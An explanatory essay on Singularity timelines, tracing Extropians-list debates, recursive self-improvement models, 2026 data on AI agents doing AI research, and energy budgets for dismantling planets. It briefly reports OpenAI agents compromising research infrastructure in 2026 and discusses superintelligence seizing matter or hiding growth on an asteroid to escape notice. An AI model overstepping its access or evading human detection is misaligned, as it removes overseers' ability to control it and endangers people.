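# How long a Singularity would take, and whether a superintelligence would use all its resources at once or stop for other things

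## What the question is and where it was first argued

The technological Singularity is the period of very rapid change that many futurists expect to follow the creation of superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Since the 1990s, writers who agree that such a mind is possible have disagreed about what would happen once it exists. Some expected it to transform the Earth within days or weeks. Others considered the energy needed to move planets and expected the changes to take a thousand years or more. Settling distant galaxies would take billions of years, even at close to the speed of light. Writers also disagreed about whether a superintelligence able to rebuild everything within its reach would do so immediately, or might choose to stop partway and leave most of the solar system untouched.

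### Good, Vinge and the takeoff

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this feedback loop, in which each gain speeds the next, an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His argument concerns the ability to design machines, and does not establish how fast the loop would run or imply that the machine would go on to rebuild its surroundings.

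Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, attached the word "Singularity" to Good's idea. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, credited John von Neumann with an earlier use of the term, but thought von Neumann meant only ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered the creation of superhuman minds the essence of the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay's phrase "in a matter of hours" describes major changes in the fiction of another novelist, Greg Bear. Speaking for himself, Vinge asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman mind appeared, and answered that he had only analogies.

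Vinge's main analogy is with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such trials at much higher speed would bring a similar speedup. This is a decent reason to expect faster problem-solving but a weaker one to expect faster construction, since a bridge still takes years to build after the engineers finish the drawings. Vinge also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

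Later writers sorted the possibilities by speed. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks. In a soft takeoff, this takes years or decades, and society has time to adjust. Both terms mainly describe growth in ability, but people often use them for physical change too. This causes confusion, because an AI could in principle improve itself enormously in an afternoon and still have to wait for slow physical processes, such as heating a furnace.

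The length of a Singularity also depends on whether it is measured in objective time, by an outside clock, or in subjective time, by the amount of thinking a mind does. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Hal Finney (1996) responded to an outline by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computers double in power every two subjective years. Finney pointed out that if everyone thinks and lives ten times as fast, progress runs ten times faster in objective time but no faster for the people living through it. He also noted that people were using "Singularity" in at least two senses, for a literally infinite rate of progress and for a horizon beyond which earlier people could not comprehend events. Neither sense describes something with much of a duration, so to ask how long a Singularity takes, one has to treat it as a process that starts with superintelligence and runs until the world reaches some stated condition.

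### The Extropians list

Finney was writing on the Extropians mailing list, where much of the early argument took place. The Extropians were technological optimists, most of them libertarian, who took their name from *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988. According to *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, they tended to advocate space development, life extension, artificial intelligence and the like, and their first principle was "Boundless Expansion". At first, only paying members could join the mailing list, and they were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders. A member recalled in an exchange preserved in Yudkowsky's *Re: Nextropians* (1999) that nobody archived the early years.

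The members argued about timing partly because they came from fields with different ways of thinking about it. A programmer in the 1990s had watched hardware double in speed every couple of years, an economist was used to growth rates of a few percent, and a philosopher was more likely to ask what the new mind would value. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people from these fields to discuss one text. He found that conversations on the subject ranged too widely to examine anything critically, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. They included Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thirteen wrote comments, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the list for two weeks in September 1998.

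Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a hostile portrait of the movement, described a group that wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible. The members who wrote the old messages held boundless expansion as their first principle, so they were not neutral judges of whether a superintelligence would expand. This makes the members who doubted it more interesting.

### The machines they had in mind

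Most of the fast scenarios rely on self-replicating machines, which build working copies of themselves from raw material. Each copy can make further copies, so the stock doubles at regular intervals for as long as material and energy last. Thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion. That takes a month if the doubling time is a day, and thirty years if it is a year, so much of the disagreement is about the doubling time.

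Molecular nanotechnology, popularised mainly by the engineer Eric Drexler, means building machinery with atomic precision. It would make the doubling time short because its central device, the assembler, is a molecular machine that could build other molecular machines, including more assemblers. Hibbert and colleagues cited bacteria, some of which reproduce in as little as fifteen minutes, as proof that machinery on this scale works. They anticipated desktop factories that could copy themselves in hours. Finney doubted that anyone could predict when the technology would arrive. An assembler would contain millions of atoms, and building the first one without another assembler is very hard.

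The usual view on the list was that all this machinery would make computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Finding a design that reaches that limit exactly might take a very long time, but *RE: Post Singularity Earth* (2002), a message to the list, sensibly replied that computronium need not be optimal to be very useful.

Large-scale computing needs power, and the Sun is the largest nearby source. A Dyson swarm is a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. It is named after Freeman Dyson, who proposed in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) that astronomers look for the waste heat of civilisations that had enclosed their stars. A swarm would need continual maintenance. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) reports an analysis in which gravitational disturbances gradually push the collectors of an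 abandoned swarm into one another's paths. The collisions make fragments, which cause more collisions until the whole structure is dust.

Robert Bradbury, a regular on the list, proposed the most ambitious design. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) gave the name "Matrioshka brain" to a set of computronium shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs hot on direct starlight, and each shell further out runs on waste heat from the one inside it, using materials suited to its lower temperature. Bradbury estimated that this arrangement might use 80 to 90 percent of the star's energy, against about 30 percent for a single shell. He estimated its capacity for thought at no less than a thousand trillion times that of the human population. Jupiter brains, the planet-sized computers the list had earlier favoured, would melt if they used a star's whole output.

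### Full optimisation and four endpoints

Full optimisation means putting all reachable matter and energy to the use that best serves a mind's goals. The speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit what is reachable. The best use depends on the goals, so it need not be computronium. A mind that valued forests above all would cover planets with trees. Matter must also be used to count as optimised, so if a mind leaves Jupiter in its orbit because it wants nothing more, Jupiter remains unoptimised. If the mind leaves Jupiter alone because it expects to get more out of it later, it is only delaying optimisation.

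A mind could get most of the benefit long before reaching that state. *Re: IA vs. AI* (1999), another message to the list, estimates that taking apart a single planet to capture the Sun's full output would raise the available power to about ten trillion times Earth's. Taking apart most of the other planets as well might increase computing capacity only three- or fourfold, because additional shells bring diminishing returns. How much of the solar system survives depends on whether a superintelligence would seek that last increase.

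The length of a Singularity therefore depends on where one stops the clock, and there are four natural places to do it.

Intelligence itself may level off once a mind has made every improvement open to it. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Dan Clemmensen (1996) imagined a mind that arises from software on the internet and rewrites its own code until it makes the best possible use of every computer it can get hold of. He thought this would take a few hours at most. Its intelligence would then level off, though perhaps not permanently, since new hardware would let the growth resume.

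Rebuilding the Earth's surface would take machines as well as thought, so the superintelligence in Clemmensen's scenario would buy control of suitable companies and order machine tools, which would then make more tools. He thought a planner of human intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this stage, and that a superintelligence might manage it in hours. He declined to predict the next stage, which would use assemblers. The figures aren't based on any calculation, and they assume that factories could fill unfamiliar orders at once, but they illustrate the fastest scenarios of the period.

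Converting the solar system is a larger job by many orders of magnitude. Dyson estimated, in a passage quoted in Preposterous Universe's *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* (2008), that population and industry could expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years at a growth rate of 1 percent a year. He was thinking of a civilisation that grew at a human pace. Self-replicating machines that doubled once a year would achieve the same growth in forty years, if materials and energy could keep up. Bradbury and Leitl disagreed in May 2002 about whether they could. Bradbury (2002), in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, allowed at least a thousand years, while Eugen Leitl (2002), replying under the same heading, expected machines to dim the Sun before many years had passed.

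A short doubling time would hardly speed up settling the reachable universe, because there is no known way for even a superintelligence to shorten the journeys. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, the Milky Way is roughly a hundred thousand light years across, and the most distant galaxies a ship could ever reach are billions of light years away.

Two people who answer "a few hours" and "billions of years" may agree on every fact but have different endpoints in mind for the Singularity. The solar system could look much the same a century after a hard takeoff in intelligence.

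### Could it, and would it?

Physics and engineering set the minimum time a superintelligence would need to reach each endpoint. It could take longer, or never get there, depending on whether its goals gave it a reason to try and how urgently it tried.

Clemmensen saw the distinction early. He assumed that the mind produced by the Singularity could achieve anything consistent with the laws of physics, and concluded that "we cannot predict its actions without understanding its motives." For example, Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: A Challenge To All Extropians/Free Marketeers*, suggested that a superintelligence that wanted to maximise its computing resources might turn all available mass in the solar system into neutronium, the ultra-dense matter of neutron stars, to shorten the distances inside its computer.

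In *Re: Darwinian Extropy* (1996), Clemmensen also described a superintelligence that uses up its own star system in pursuit of computing power until some breakthrough leads it to drop that goal. It might never travel to other stars, since anything it sent out would bring a return only after an immense number of computing cycles. He wondered whether every superintelligence would reach the same conclusion by logic alone. Hanson (1996), in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, objected that whether something is economical depends on the preferences of whoever decides. Hanson was right, since whether a star is too far away to be worth reaching depends partly on what the traveller values.

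The same issue came up again three years later. Billy Brown had written that he could not see a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, asked why not, and argued that if the atoms left it even slightly better off, everyone could end up dead unless its makers had been wise enough to make it ethical. Brown (1999) replied under the same heading that a superintelligence with moderately advanced nanotechnology would turn a few cubic metres of matter into a computer within hours and move into it. It might then think a trillion times faster than a human, so any larger project would seem agonisingly slow, and it would leave for somewhere better suited to its purposes, such as the surface of a neutron star.

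Brown estimates that matter moves slowly and concludes that the mind will not want to wait for it. That conclusion requires a further assumption about the mind's patience. He also does not explain why a mind that leaves could not set machines to gather the atoms in its absence, which would take very little effort and leave Bostrom's worry unresolved.

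## How long the growth of intelligence itself would take

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenage member of the Extropians list and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, argued that computing power would become infinite four years after computers matched human researchers. He based this on his rule that computing power doubles every two subjective years. The argument is short enough to check line by line. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, but later models mostly keep the argument's feedback loop and change its assumptions.

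### Recursive Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Members of the list used the term loosely for the speed of computers. Yudkowsky (1996) assumed that each doubling takes researchers two years of thought. If AI programs take over the research once they match humans, they spend two years doubling the speed of computers. On the faster machines, they do the next two years' worth of thinking in one year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which comes to four years even though the doublings never end. Yudkowsky called this "recursive Moore's Law". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the same toy model to a 1985 paper by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff.

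In an argument with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky asked how minds smarter than humans could possibly reach some intermediate level and just stop there. Hanson replied that if getting smarter becomes harder fast enough, smarter beings will take longer over each improvement than their predecessors did. He thought people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky answered that recursive Moore's law would outpace the growing difficulty of any task.

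This answer doesn't work because it assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of thought, which is what Hanson was questioning. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much thought as the one before, the doublings last 2, 1.5, 1.125, … years, for a total of eight years. If each takes twice as much, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and computer speed doubles every two years indefinitely. If each takes three times as much, the doublings last 2, 3, 4.5, … years and progress slows down. All three cases have a feedback loop in which faster computers design faster computers, but only the first produces an explosion.

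### Evidence from the history of research

Hanson returned to the argument in *The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), a post in the list's discussion of Vinge. He called it the closest he had seen to a coherent case for explosive economic growth, and tested it against history. If the pace of hardware progress depends on the total amount of thinking in the world, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew. But hardware didn't improve at all for most of history, and although the population had tripled since 1930, doubling times had not shortened to match. If the pace depends only on the people who design computers, their growing numbers should have shortened the doubling time over the previous fifty years. Hanson believed this had not happened, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that hiring twice as many hardware researchers the next year would halve the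 doubling time.

The history is good evidence that progress doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, but it is weaker evidence about faster researchers. Two people working on the same problem may duplicate each other's work or lose time to meetings, while one person who thinks twice as fast avoids these problems. But if each doubling takes more work because researchers have already found the easy improvements, a faster mind faces the same difficulty. The record Hanson cited mixes these two effects, and the case for a short explosion is much stronger if most of the loss comes from duplication.

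Hanson and Finney had a similar disagreement that month. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years even though human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney suggested that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter. He expected their total power to overtake that of human brains within a few decades, and thought problem-solving ability might then grow with computing power. Hanson replied that even if everything depended on total computing power, and it kept growing at its usual rate, the result would be a doubling every two years, which would be extraordinary for an economy but much slower than a transformation in days.

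In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky conceded most of the point about his own argument. He described recursive Moore's law as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. He said nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AIs would have the same abilities as human researchers. He still considered it a pessimistic projection, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He estimated that he could build an AI of more than human ability within five years if he had a computer as powerful as the brain and a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. That range rests on his confidence in his own programming and, by his own account, on an amateur's knowledge of how fast machines could build things.

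Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, objected that the loop was already running. He noted that engineers use today's chips to lay out and simulate the next ones, and probably couldn't design current chips in two years without such help. He could see why this would produce exponential growth, but not why growth should become explosive when computers took over the part of the work still done by humans.

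### Bottlenecks at the human level

Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, was sure that people would eventually build AI of human ability, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to AI far beyond that level. He thought a human-like mind would be easy to speed up but would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. More pointed out that human scientists have not managed to raise human intelligence, so he saw no reason to expect machines of the same ability to do it quickly. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

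Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, and answered it with a more careful model. The model describes a "seed AI", a program designed to improve its own code, by its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw computing available to the program. Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on the other two, and lets the program raise its efficiency by rewriting itself. Its power is roughly fixed in the short run, because it must become intelligent enough to improve chips or manufacturing before it can add much to its hardware.

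Whether the loop keeps going depends on how large each gain in intelligence is compared with the last. If each gain is half as large as the last, an initial gain of 10 points leads to 5 more, then 2.5, and the total levels off at 20. If each gain is nine-tenths of the last, the total levels off at 100. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total keeps growing without limit. Yudkowsky called a point where the gains die away a bottleneck, and the point where they become self-sustaining the "Transcend Point". He expected the main bottleneck to come when the program could speed up its existing parts but did not yet understand its own design well enough to invent new parts. EURISKO, a learning program of the early 1980s, had hit a similar limit because it could not program itself to work in new domains.

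He took seriously the possibility that the bottleneck lies exactly at human intelligence. All humans operate at much the same level, which could be a coincidence or a sign of a barrier that every mind meets. He replied that humans have never had this feedback loop. Genes and unconscious processes of development wire the brain, and a person who becomes cleverer does not become better at wiring neurons. A program that can read and edit its own code would have the loop, and could also do things no human programmer can, such as search millions of possibilities in the middle of a thought. This is a fairly good answer to More's comparison with human scientists, but it says little about how hard the improvements are to find. A program might have complete access to its own code and still not know how to improve it.

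In this model, a seed AI that starts out inefficient can free up more computing power for later growth. Suppose the first seed AI needs a hundred times the brain's computing power to think at all. If it later becomes as efficient as the brain, its old level of thought takes up only 1 percent of its machine, and it can use the other 99 percent for further improvement. An AI that was efficient from the start would have no such reserve, and might stay at about human level for years while it waited for faster hardware. Yudkowsky thought that wait would last ten years at most. He expected a pause somewhere below human ability, followed by a sharp rise through the human level and well past it.

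The model helps to explain how far a program might get, but not how long it would take. A program with self-sustaining gains could need a second or a year for each one.

### The returns condition

More recent work expresses the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson as an equation. Much of this work comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes the classic scenario as a feedback loop in software. Such a loop can run without new factories, so it is the usual candidate for a fast explosion.

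The standard equation, as Ord sets it out, is

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is some measure of the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes the returns. If r is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is greater than 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

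To find r, modellers use an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who studied how research turns into new technology. It makes the speed of progress proportional to L^λ × A^(1 − β), where L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. λ is at most 1, and falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Ord describes a model by Davidson and other economists in which A is the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives r = 1 + λ − β.

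Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, meaning that each doubling of research input must produce more than one doubling of capability. In Jones's equation, if labour doubles at a steady rate, efficiency eventually doubles λ/β times for every doubling of labour.

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that no effort is wasted and ideas never become harder to find. These values give r = 2 and his figure of four years. The table shows how the timetable changes with r if the first doubling takes two years in every case.

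| Exponent r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 percent longer | 40 years | never |
| 1.0 | the same | 20 years | never |
| 1.2 | 13 percent shorter | 11.6 years | 15.5 years |
| 2.0 | 50 percent shorter | just under 4 years | 4 years |

A small change in the exponent adds or removes decades, and nobody can measure λ and β for research that AI has not yet done, so the equation is hard to use for prediction. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If a large workforce of AI researchers could complete it in two months, every time in the table would be twelve times shorter, and even the case with diminishing returns would give a thousandfold improvement in a little over three years.

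In this model, A is the amount of AI labour a computer can supply, so the model describes an explosion of labour, as Ord notes. It leaves out improvements in the quality of thought. Yudkowsky called his own projection pessimistic because it left them out too. These improvements are hard to measure because intelligence has no agreed unit. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI is improving exponentially may therefore depend as much on the scale as on the AI.

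### Generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish a better system before anyone can use that system to build the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and shows that capability cannot reach infinity by a definite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

If every trip takes at least a month, an AI can make at most twelve trips in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total at the end of the year is finite, however large the individual steps are. To reach infinity, the AI would have to fit infinitely many trips into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's series. Making each trip shorter than the last may not be enough. If the trips take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … of a year, their sum grows without limit, so the AI never finishes them all.

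Suppose each of Yudkowsky's doublings in computer speed takes at least a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 46.5 months computers are 32 times as fast. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now takes a month, as does every doubling after it. At the end of the fourth year, when the original argument predicts infinite speed, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast. Speed doesn't become infinite, but it keeps doubling every month, which is still faster than anything in the history of technology.

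With a floor of one year on the doubling time, the first doubling takes two years and each of the others takes one, so computers are only about 500 times as fast after ten years. With a floor of one month, ten years would leave time for 78 doublings, making computers about 3 × 10²³ times as fast, but some physical limit would surely have stopped the process by then.

This arithmetic assumes that each generation improves on the last by the same factor. If the factor keeps growing, so that AI becomes twice as good, then four times, then sixteen times, capability grows faster than any exponential even when every generation takes a month. This is why Ord separates generation time from doubling time. Doubling time can fall towards zero because each generation brings larger gains, even if the generations stay the same length. This kind of growth never reaches infinity, but people living through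 it might not notice the difference between it and growth that does.

The length of the loop depends on which part of AI one is improving. Ord estimates that it takes seconds to redesign the scaffold, the ordinary software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. Designing a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements first. A model can keep rewriting its own scaffold, but there is eventually little left to gain because the model itself stays the same.

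Faster training could shorten the middle loop. Ord discusses a 2025 proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each generation of AI finds ways to train the next one faster. Neither they nor Ord expects this to continue indefinitely. Training time eventually gets close to its minimum, and the growth rate stops rising.

### Where the growth would level off

How long the growth of intelligence takes also depends on where it ends. A process that improves AI a millionfold before levelling off needs about twenty doublings, which would take less than two years at one doubling a month and about twenty years at one a year.

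Ord lists several possible ceilings. Intelligence itself may have limits, since even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn facts and cannot predict a chaotic system far ahead. Any mind can do only so much with a given amount of matter and energy. Silicon chips may have a lower ceiling than other hardware, and neural networks a lower one than other kinds of program. An AI may lack data on things people rarely write down, or growth may stall early because of a weakness in the AI that began it.

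If an explosion stops at one of the lower ceilings, it could be over in a few months and leave an AI that is superhuman but far from the limits of physics. Growth might then resume when someone invents a new kind of chip, much as Clemmensen's internet mind would start growing again when it obtained more hardware. It is unclear whether this would count as one long explosion or several short ones. A mind might also need more than its own star can supply to reach the highest levels, and the last part of its growth would then have to wait for interstellar travel.

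Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through four phases. In the first, humans do the research and AI improves exponentially at its present rate. In the second, AI takes over more of the work, so generations become shorter and the growth rate rises. In the third, machines do all the work and generations can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but much faster. In the fourth, the improvements run out and growth levels off. If so, Yudkowsky was roughly right about the second phase and Sullivan about the third.

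### AI research by AI in 2026

For most of this debate, people could observe the feedback loop only in weak forms such as chip-design software. By 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their research AI performs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that until June its coding agents (AI programs that write and run code on their own) worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The company believed it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

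OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, with 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent for those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

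These figures partly answer Finney's suggestion that computers did too little of the thinking to affect the pace of progress, since they now do a good deal of it at OpenAI. But an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, and the agents do little of the work that sets the direction of research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output in OpenAI's September figures. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

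The timetable depends heavily on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work of research instantly and humans do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes five times as fast, and an improvement that used to take two years takes about five months. If AI does 95 percent, research goes twenty times as fast and the same improvement takes five or six weeks. Most of the acceleration would come very late, when AI learned to do the last few kinds of work. A company might see modest gains for years and then very large ones within months, or the last 5 percent might consist of experiments that nobody can speed up.

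Computer code is the easiest output to count, but it is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, which all implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's note said that easier coding allowed more tests of product ideas, but that good ideas came along about as often as before. METR (2026) warns that research productivity is difficult to infer from the amount of code.

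Software in general shows a similar gap. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of software releases. Hanson's 1998 objection applies almost unchanged, since a large increase in one input to research does not produce an equal increase in results if the other inputs stay the same.

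Measuring AI capability directly would be better, and there is some evidence that it has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures began to rise faster around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so the speedup may not be general. It also came well before agents did much of the research at OpenAI, so a new training method is a more likely cause than the feedback loop.

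Even a clear speedup from AI labour would not show how long an explosion would last. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, points out that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. A large gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and each new system may take more resources to check. Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Whether growth is heading for infinity depends on the returns at every future level of capability, which cannot be measured from the present level. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These figures would at least show whether generations are getting shorter, which the reports on hours worked and tasks completed cannot show.

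A short timetable also doesn't require an explosion. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then never speeds it up further. Thirty years of AI research at the old rate would then take three years, though Vinge's "month or two" would be out of reach.

People can also lengthen the loop on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. In August it restricted work on its Astra model over concerns about the model's hacking abilities. The computing power OpenAI devoted to Astra-class models in the affected training fell by a further 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The restrictions slowed work on the most capable model but hardly changed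 total computing use in that kind of training.

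## How long it takes to rebuild a planet, a solar system and a galaxy

In May 2002 Robert Bradbury, Eugen Leitl and Lee Corbin argued on the Extropians list about how soon a superintelligence could convert the matter around it. Their answers ranged from a few days to more than a thousand years. Bradbury gave the longest estimate, arguing that even a very clever AI would need energy to lift material away from planets and moons, and would have to move it around the solar system. He expected it to start with carbon-rich bodies far from the Sun, such as Uranus and the large moons Titan and Triton, and to leave the iron cores of planets like the Earth until last. Computronium (matter arranged to compute) inside the Earth would need cooling towers a hundred kilometres high. He concluded that humanity would have at least a thousand years to adapt.

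Leitl agreed that growth has physical limits, but argued that machines could start with small rocks, which are easier to use because they are already scattered through space and have almost no gravity. The machines could use the Moon soon afterwards, and he thought they would dim the Sun before many years had passed. In *Post Singularity Earth*, Corbin (2002) accepted that the Earth's core was safe for a while, but asked why an AI couldn't radically transform the surface within days or weeks. He wrote that in some likely scenarios people wouldn't have a thousand minutes.

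Corbin, Leitl and Bradbury could all be right, because they were describing different projects. Corbin meant a layer on one planet, Leitl meant a cloud of solar collectors, which needs less than a thousandth of the mass of the planets, and Bradbury meant rebuilding the planets themselves. A superintelligence could cover the Earth in a month, dim the Sun with collectors in a decade and still be working on Jupiter a thousand years later.

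### The surface of the Earth

A rough energy budget shows how much material could be rebuilt in Corbin's version. Making useful materials out of rock and air takes roughly 10 megajoules per kilogram, and each square metre of ground receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. The top centimetre of soil weighs about 15 kilograms per square metre, so rebuilding it would take nine days of sunlight, and rebuilding the top metre would take more than two years. "Days or weeks" is therefore reasonable for a thin layer, if machines already cover the ground and waste almost nothing. Leitl expected the machines to burn plants and soil as well, which would speed up the work but heat the surface.

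Bradbury objected that the AI would first have to work out what to build. Atoms can fill a cubic nanometre in about 10¹⁴⁸ ways, and no AI could search more than a tiny fraction of these in a few days. As Leitl and Corbin replied, this matters little if the design only has to be useful. But Leitl also thought about ten years of research with 2002 technology would be enough to make computronium, which was far too optimistic. The design work could easily take longer than the construction.

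They also disagreed about where the AI would go first. Corbin pointed out that spreading across the Earth is much easier than reaching space. Bradbury answered that someone could send just one small self-replicating robot to a nearby asteroid and transmit better designs to it by radio or laser. He estimated that an asteroid about a kilometre in radius has room for computers equal to 4 × 10²⁰ human brains, ignoring limits on power and cooling. Rapid growth on Earth would also give off enough heat for people to detect it and try to stop it, while growth on an asteroid might escape notice.

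### Doublings and joules

A 1,000-tonne seed factory that can copy itself from local material would need 58 doublings to turn all of Mercury into copies of itself. Mercury's mass is 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, about 3 × 10¹⁷ times the factory's, and 2⁵⁸ is about 3 × 10¹⁷. The conversion would take 58 years at one doubling a year, or just under five years at one a month.

Pulling all of a planet's matter apart against its own gravity takes at least its gravitational binding energy. For a ball of uniform density this is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass and R is the radius. For the Earth it comes to about 2 × 10³² joules. The Sun gives out that much energy in a week, but the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take about 40 million years to supply it.

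| Body | Doublings from a 1,000-tonne seed | Time at one doubling a month | Least energy to take it apart | Time for the Sun to give out that energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 56 | 4.7 years | 1.2 × 10²⁹ joules | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 58 | 4.8 years | 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 62 | 5.2 years | 2.2 × 10³² joules | 1 week |
| Jupiter | 71 | 5.9 years | 2 × 10³⁶ joules | 170 years |

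The number of doublings depends little on a planet's size. Jupiter is almost six thousand times as massive as Mercury but needs only thirteen more doublings. The energy needed to take a planet apart grows much faster, because binding energy rises with the square of the mass. Once machines have surrounded the Sun with collectors, the doubling time determines how long the rocky planets take. For Jupiter, the Sun's output is too low to supply the energy quickly.

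Dyson reached a similar conclusion about Jupiter. According to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, he estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging the material would require about 800 years of the Sun's entire output. Jupiter contains about 70 percent of the mass of all the planets, so a superintelligence that wanted all of that mass might well need Bradbury's thousand years. It could go faster by fusing about a hundred-thousandth of Jupiter's hydrogen for energy, but finishing in a century would require reactors with eight times the power of the Sun.

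Bradbury's order of work also slows things down. Triton is about thirty times as far from the Sun as Earth, and a collector there receives roughly 1/6,000 of the sunlight it would receive near Mercury. If sunlight alone set the pace, machines that doubled every month at Mercury would take 500 years to double once at Triton. Three years earlier, Bradbury had favoured Mercury for this reason. An AI would probably start near the Sun and send power outwards later.

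Even then, a superintelligence might never finish rebuilding, because a solar system fully optimised for one problem could be poorly arranged for another. Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, expected it to keep redesigning its computers for whatever it wanted to think about next. Each redesign would take time and energy, and shortages of rare elements would limit how much of any one design it could build.

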